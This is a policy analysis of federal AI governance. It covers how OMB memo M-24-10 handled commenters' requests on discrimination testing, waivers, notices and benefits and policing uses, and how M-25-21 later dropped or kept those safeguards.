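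The final memo kept the draft's exact wording for the two general grounds for a waiver, without adding the examples or definition that Upturn wanted. It also left the gap that Upturn had noticed in the exception for applicable law. Agencies still did not have to name the law that stopped them from following a practice, though they might do so when justifying a waiver.

Young even added two grounds for waiving one practice, letting people choose a human instead of AI. A Chief AI Officer could waive it by showing that the human alternative would be less fair (for example, because it had a disparate impact) or would cause the agency "undue hardship". The fairness ground resembles the RegLab group's argument that agencies should compare AI with the process it replaces. Undue hardship is probably easier to show than an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

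Under the final memo, no civil rights official had to approve a waiver or see it in advance. Chief AI Officers had to coordinate with "other relevant officials", as in the draft, but Young did not say who they were. Large agencies still had to include civil rights officials on their AI governance boards, but she gave the boards no specific role in granting waivers and reduced their minimum number of meetings from four a year to two.

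Other groups had proposed different checks on the Chief AI Officer. The Center for American Progress wanted a public master list of waivers and a way to take disputed ones to the deputy secretary, to whom it expected the Chief AI Officer to report. CDT wanted a strong presumption against granting waivers and suggested borrowing from administrative law. Agencies sometimes claim "good cause" for skipping the normal steps in making a regulation, and courts have rejected claims that rested on a bare assertion of an emergency or on the agency's own efficiency goals. OMB could have used those cases to define an unacceptable impediment without inventing a standard. The Legal Defense Fund also backed tighter limits on waivers, as one of the groups behind the joint paper of January 2024.

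The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted agencies to also be able to grant waivers to protect organisations' sensitive information, but Young did not add this ground.

OMB acknowledged the concern that Chief AI Officers had too much discretion. It listed four remedies commenters had proposed: publishing waivers, reviewing them periodically, limiting their duration and abolishing them. It said it had made waivers more transparent and added oversight, citing the yearly certification and public summaries. It did not explain why it had rejected time limits or left the grounds for waivers undefined.

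OMB did not name the commenters whose advice it followed. Upturn, CDT and the Center for American Progress all asked that agencies disclose waivers, and other submissions among the 208 may have too. The match between Upturn's request and the final text therefore does not show that Upturn caused the change.

### Publishing the results of testing

Young kept the draft's requirement that agencies document the minimum practices and report on them to OMB. She also recommended, but did not require, that agencies keep records of decisions about whether to stop using a system because of discrimination, and publish them where law and policy allowed. This met part of Upturn's request. In their inventories, agencies had to report the risks of rights-impacting AI, including "risks of inequitable outcomes", and how they were managing those risks. They did not have to publish selection rates or list the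 alternative models they had tried.

Young also told agencies to ask affected communities about the agencies' approach to the minimum practices. The draft had not specified this. Upturn had wanted those communities to comment on whether an agency had reduced a disparity enough. Under M-24-10, an agency could consult them without showing them its test results, the problem Upturn had described.

OMB said it had rejected stricter publication rules because they could cause conflict or confusion. Existing laws and policies already limit the release of some information, including classified material, sensitive law enforcement information, personal data and records of internal deliberation. OMB was responding in particular to commenters who wanted agencies to publish source code and training data. SIIA had also objected to disclosing training data, but on the grounds that it was a valuable trade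 secret.

These objections are weaker against Upturn's requests. A table of approval rates by race reveals no source code and, if the groups are large enough, nothing about any individual. A description of the models an agency rejected might reveal internal deliberations, but the agency could withhold that part and still publish the test results. Young had already written similar exceptions into the rules on publishing waivers.

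## What did the rules mean for public benefits and policing, and did they last?

Under M-24-10, federal agencies had to test AI for discrimination if they used it to decide benefits claims or identify criminal suspects. They had to comply by 1 December 2024, and OMB replaced the memo about four months later. The new memo, M-25-21, covers most of the same benefits and policing uses but drops the explicit requirement to compare results across demographic groups. Neither memo bound the states, which run programmes such as Medicaid and food assistance.

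Upturn wrote almost nothing about public benefits or policing, but its requests still mattered for both because the same testing and waiver rules applied to every rights-impacting use.

An agency could waive a practice that increased "risks to safety or rights overall". Upturn asked OMB to specify that this meant risks from the uses on its lists, not risks to safety or rights in general, but Young did not add that limit. It would have mattered particularly for policing, because without it a law enforcement agency could argue that testing a face-matching tool would delay arrests and so endanger the public.

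### Which uses were on the lists

On OMB's list of presumed rights-impacting uses, the entries for benefits and law enforcement changed in several places:

| Use | Draft | M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding eligibility | For "government benefits or services" | For "critical government resources or services" |
| Detecting fraud | Any fraud | Fraudulent use of government services |
| Setting penalties in benefits cases | Listed | Listed |
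| Forecasting crime | Listed | Listed |
| Matching faces | Listed, with iris matching | Listed, with fingerprints and gait added |
| Detecting gunshots | Not listed | Listed |
| Reading licence plates | Listed | Listed for tracking personal vehicles over time in public |
| Influence the AI must have | Controls or "meaningfully" influences the outcome | Controls or "significantly" influences the outcome |

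The word "critical" probably excluded few benefits, since Young counted healthcare, public housing and social services as critical. The fraud entry narrowed more, since the draft's wording would have covered a model that looks for false invoices from contractors and the final wording probably would not.

Young did not define "significantly influence", and she had not defined "meaningfully influence" either. Suppose a model ranks benefits claims by how suspicious they look, and investigators check the highest-ranked claims first. The ranking meaningfully influences who loses their benefits, but an agency could argue that the influence isn't significant because an investigator decides each case.

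The agency could also avoid the rules if its Chief AI Officer found that the ranking was not "a principal basis" for the decision and so did not meet the definition of rights-impacting AI. This was the more important limit on the rules because it applied even to uses on the list. The agency had to publish a summary of the finding where the law allowed.

Some commenters wanted OMB to ban predictive policing. The joint CDT paper, which Upturn co-signed, asked for bans on other uses, including emotion recognition and one-to-many facial recognition, which searches for a face among many stored ones. OMB declined to ban any use, replying that agencies already had to avoid AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, and that it did not want to rule out beneficial uses. It put crime forecasting, emotion detection and one-to-many identification in public places on the list, so agencies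 could use them if they followed the safeguards.

### A denied claim under M-24-10

Suppose Ana, a veteran, applies to a federal agency for a disability payment. A model scores her medical evidence, and a caseworker rejects the claim mainly because of the score.

Young required the agency to describe the model in plain language in its public inventory, and to tell applicants like Ana that it was using AI. Where practicable, it also had to let her choose a human alternative. That option had to be easy to find and use.

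After rejecting the claim, the agency had to notify Ana of the AI's role, tell her how to contact the agency and, if she had a right to appeal, explain that right. It did not have to explain the decision unless another law or policy required it to. The joint CDT paper had asked that agencies be required to explain decisions. OMB thought government decisions were too varied for a single rule on notices, and pointed out that other laws on notice still applied.

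Ana could then ask a person to reconsider the decision, again where practicable. The agency could use its existing appeals process for this. If it couldn't offer an appeal, it had to arrange some other form of human oversight.

The rules were weaker if the agency used a model solely to detect fraud. It would still have to notify Ana if the model led it to treat her claim as fraudulent, but it would not have to offer an opt-out. Criminal investigations had the same exception. Without it, people filing false claims would opt out to avoid detection, but it also took the option away from honest applicants screened by the model. The joint paper did not ask OMB to change the exception.

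Ana could not have sued the agency for breaking these rules, because Young stated that the memo created no rights for the public. She would have had to rely on other laws, such as those on benefits appeals.

Even a good appeals process would not remove a disparity between groups. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 200 people from one group and 400 from another group of the same size. If one in ten of those people in each group appeals and every appeal succeeds, 180 and 360 people remain wrongly rejected, so the second group still has twice as many. Ana could win her appeal without learning about this gap. The agency would find it by comparing the groups, but she would find out only if the agency published the results, as Upturn wanted.

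### Where the rules stopped

If Ana had applied to her state for food assistance, M-24-10 would not have protected her, even though the federal government funds the programme. Young only encouraged federal agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting conditions for funding, including grants that local police departments might use to buy crime-forecasting tools.

The ACLU (2023) had asked OMB to extend the memo to federally funded programmes, and the joint CDT paper repeated the request. OMB replied that federal funding was outside the memo's scope because the two AI statutes and President Biden's order focused on agencies' own use of AI. That reasonably answers the request to regulate state programmes, but OMB did not address the groups' more modest request to make each Chief AI Officer responsible for managing the risks of AI that their agency funded.

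Another gap was that Young excluded software that follows only rules written by people, although she included even very simple models that learn from data. Officials could therefore write a formula that cut people's benefits without having to test it under the memo. The joint paper asked OMB to make clear that older, less advanced algorithms were covered. OMB refused to add automated decision systems to its definition of AI, saying that some of them do not use AI.

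The main worry about policing and immigration was the exclusion of national security systems. Some commenters feared that an agency could avoid the safeguards by giving a system a trivial national security purpose. The joint CDT paper asked OMB to say clearly that law enforcement and immigration agencies were covered, and to reconsider the exclusion for systems with both security and ordinary uses.

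OMB answered that President Biden had reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum, and that federal law limits which systems can have that label. OMB had little choice about excluding these systems, but it could have explained how the rules applied to systems used for both national security and other purposes. Some commenters had asked for this explanation, but Young did not add one. Law enforcement agencies were not exempt as such, since the memo applied to all executive departments.

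Young let agencies withhold sensitive law enforcement information from their inventories and, during an active investigation, delay telling people that AI had influenced a decision. In some cases, the notice might come only before a defendant's trial. The joint paper recommended that agencies give detailed reasons for each exemption from public reporting and interpret the law enforcement exemption narrowly. OMB said that existing laws and policies already limited what agencies could publish.

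However, Young required agencies to publish yearly totals for the uses they left out of their inventories, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they followed the minimum practices. In the draft, only the Department of Defense had to report such figures, and only to OMB. The totals could show, for example, that an agency had ten unlisted systems that affected rights, but not what those systems did.

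Some commenters also wanted Chief AI Officers at law enforcement agencies to have expertise in civil rights. OMB declined, saying it wanted guidance that would work for agencies of very different sizes and missions. The officers who decided whether to grant waivers for policing tools therefore needed expertise in AI but not in civil rights.

### How long the safeguards lasted

OMB could extend the December 2024 deadline for a particular use by up to a year. An agency with a full extension would have had until 1 December 2025. M-24-10 was no longer in force by then, so the agency could have used its system for as long as the memo applied without completing the required tests.

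The Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) describes some of the preparation. OMB set up a council of Chief AI Officers, expanded the inventory and ran AI training for more than 14,000 participants from nearly 200 government organisations. These steps show that agencies were preparing to manage AI, but not that anyone tested a benefits or policing system for discrimination.

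President Trump's revocation of the Biden AI order in January 2025 did not address what agencies had already done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. M-24-10 stayed in place until 3 April 2025, when OMB rescinded it and issued M-25-21.

The administration argued mainly that the old rules slowed agencies down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called the previous approach "risk-averse" and promised to remove unnecessary restrictions while keeping strong protections for privacy and civil rights. It described Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". In a statement published by the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

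The minimum practices can explain only a little of the delay, though Barbaccia may be right about bureaucracy in general. The practices had been mandatory for four months and applied only to AI that affected rights or safety. The fact sheet gives no estimate of what the discrimination tests cost and does not list any projects they held up.

### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI", and reduced the number of minimum practices to seven. The changes were uneven:

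| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for disparities across demographic groups | Required | No explicit requirement |
| Mitigate disparities that decrease equity | Required | Dropped |
| Address unlawful discrimination | Mitigate it or stop using the AI | Plan for it in the impact assessment and monitor for possible violations |
| Notify people of adverse decisions | Required | Dropped |
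| Let people choose a human instead | Where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilots |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | "When appropriate" |
| General grounds for waivers | Two | The same two |
| Publish summaries of waivers | Required | Required |

The waiver rules stayed almost the same. Chief AI Officers must still certify each waiver every year and report new ones to OMB within 30 days. OMB also left out the exception for applicable law that had worried Upturn. An agency that does not follow the minimum practices must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver or is running an exempt pilot.

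The pilot exemption is new, and it could become a loophole. An agency can try out high-impact AI without the full safeguards if the pilot is "of limited scale and duration" and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. OMB did not set a maximum number of people or months, so an agency could test a benefits model on thousands of real claims and still call it a pilot.

Discrimination testing changed the most. Agencies must still assess an AI's potential impact on civil rights before using it, then monitor it for harms that may break civil rights law. A careful agency would compare approval rates by race, but others could describe the risk in general terms, run no comparison, and find nothing they had to fix. OMB requires agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, but this doesn't help when an agency hasn't noticed them.

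Under M-25-21, Ana could still appeal, but the agency would no longer have to tell her that AI had contributed to the rejection, so she might not know to challenge the model's score. The agency would also no longer have to let her choose a human instead of AI from the start.

OMB kept benefits eligibility, benefits fraud, crime forecasting and face matching on its list of presumed high-impact uses. It removed the entries for child welfare, education, emotion detection and deciding who gets a financial audit. The audit entry had covered Upturn's main example, the IRS models. The IRS could still class an audit model as high-impact under the general definition, but OMB no longer presumes that it is.

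Brookings saw the new memos as a sign of continuity. That is fair for the oversight procedures, since agencies kept their Chief AI Officers, inventories, waivers and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems. There was less continuity in the discrimination rules. Under M-24-10, at least on a broad reading, a benefits agency that found a large but lawful racial disparity had a duty to mitigate it, and the new memos include no such explicit duty.

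On 23 April 2025, less than three weeks after OMB issued M-25-21, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. He made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that impose it. The order gave agencies less reason to test their own systems for unintended disparities, and made federal enforcement less likely if they found one and left it alone. It did not repeal Title VII or forbid such testing.

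By 3 April 2026, a year after OMB issued the memo, agencies had to either document how they followed the new minimum practices for each high-impact use or safely stop using the AI. This deadline was 20 months later than the August 2024 deadline in Young's draft, and the new test for discrimination was weaker.
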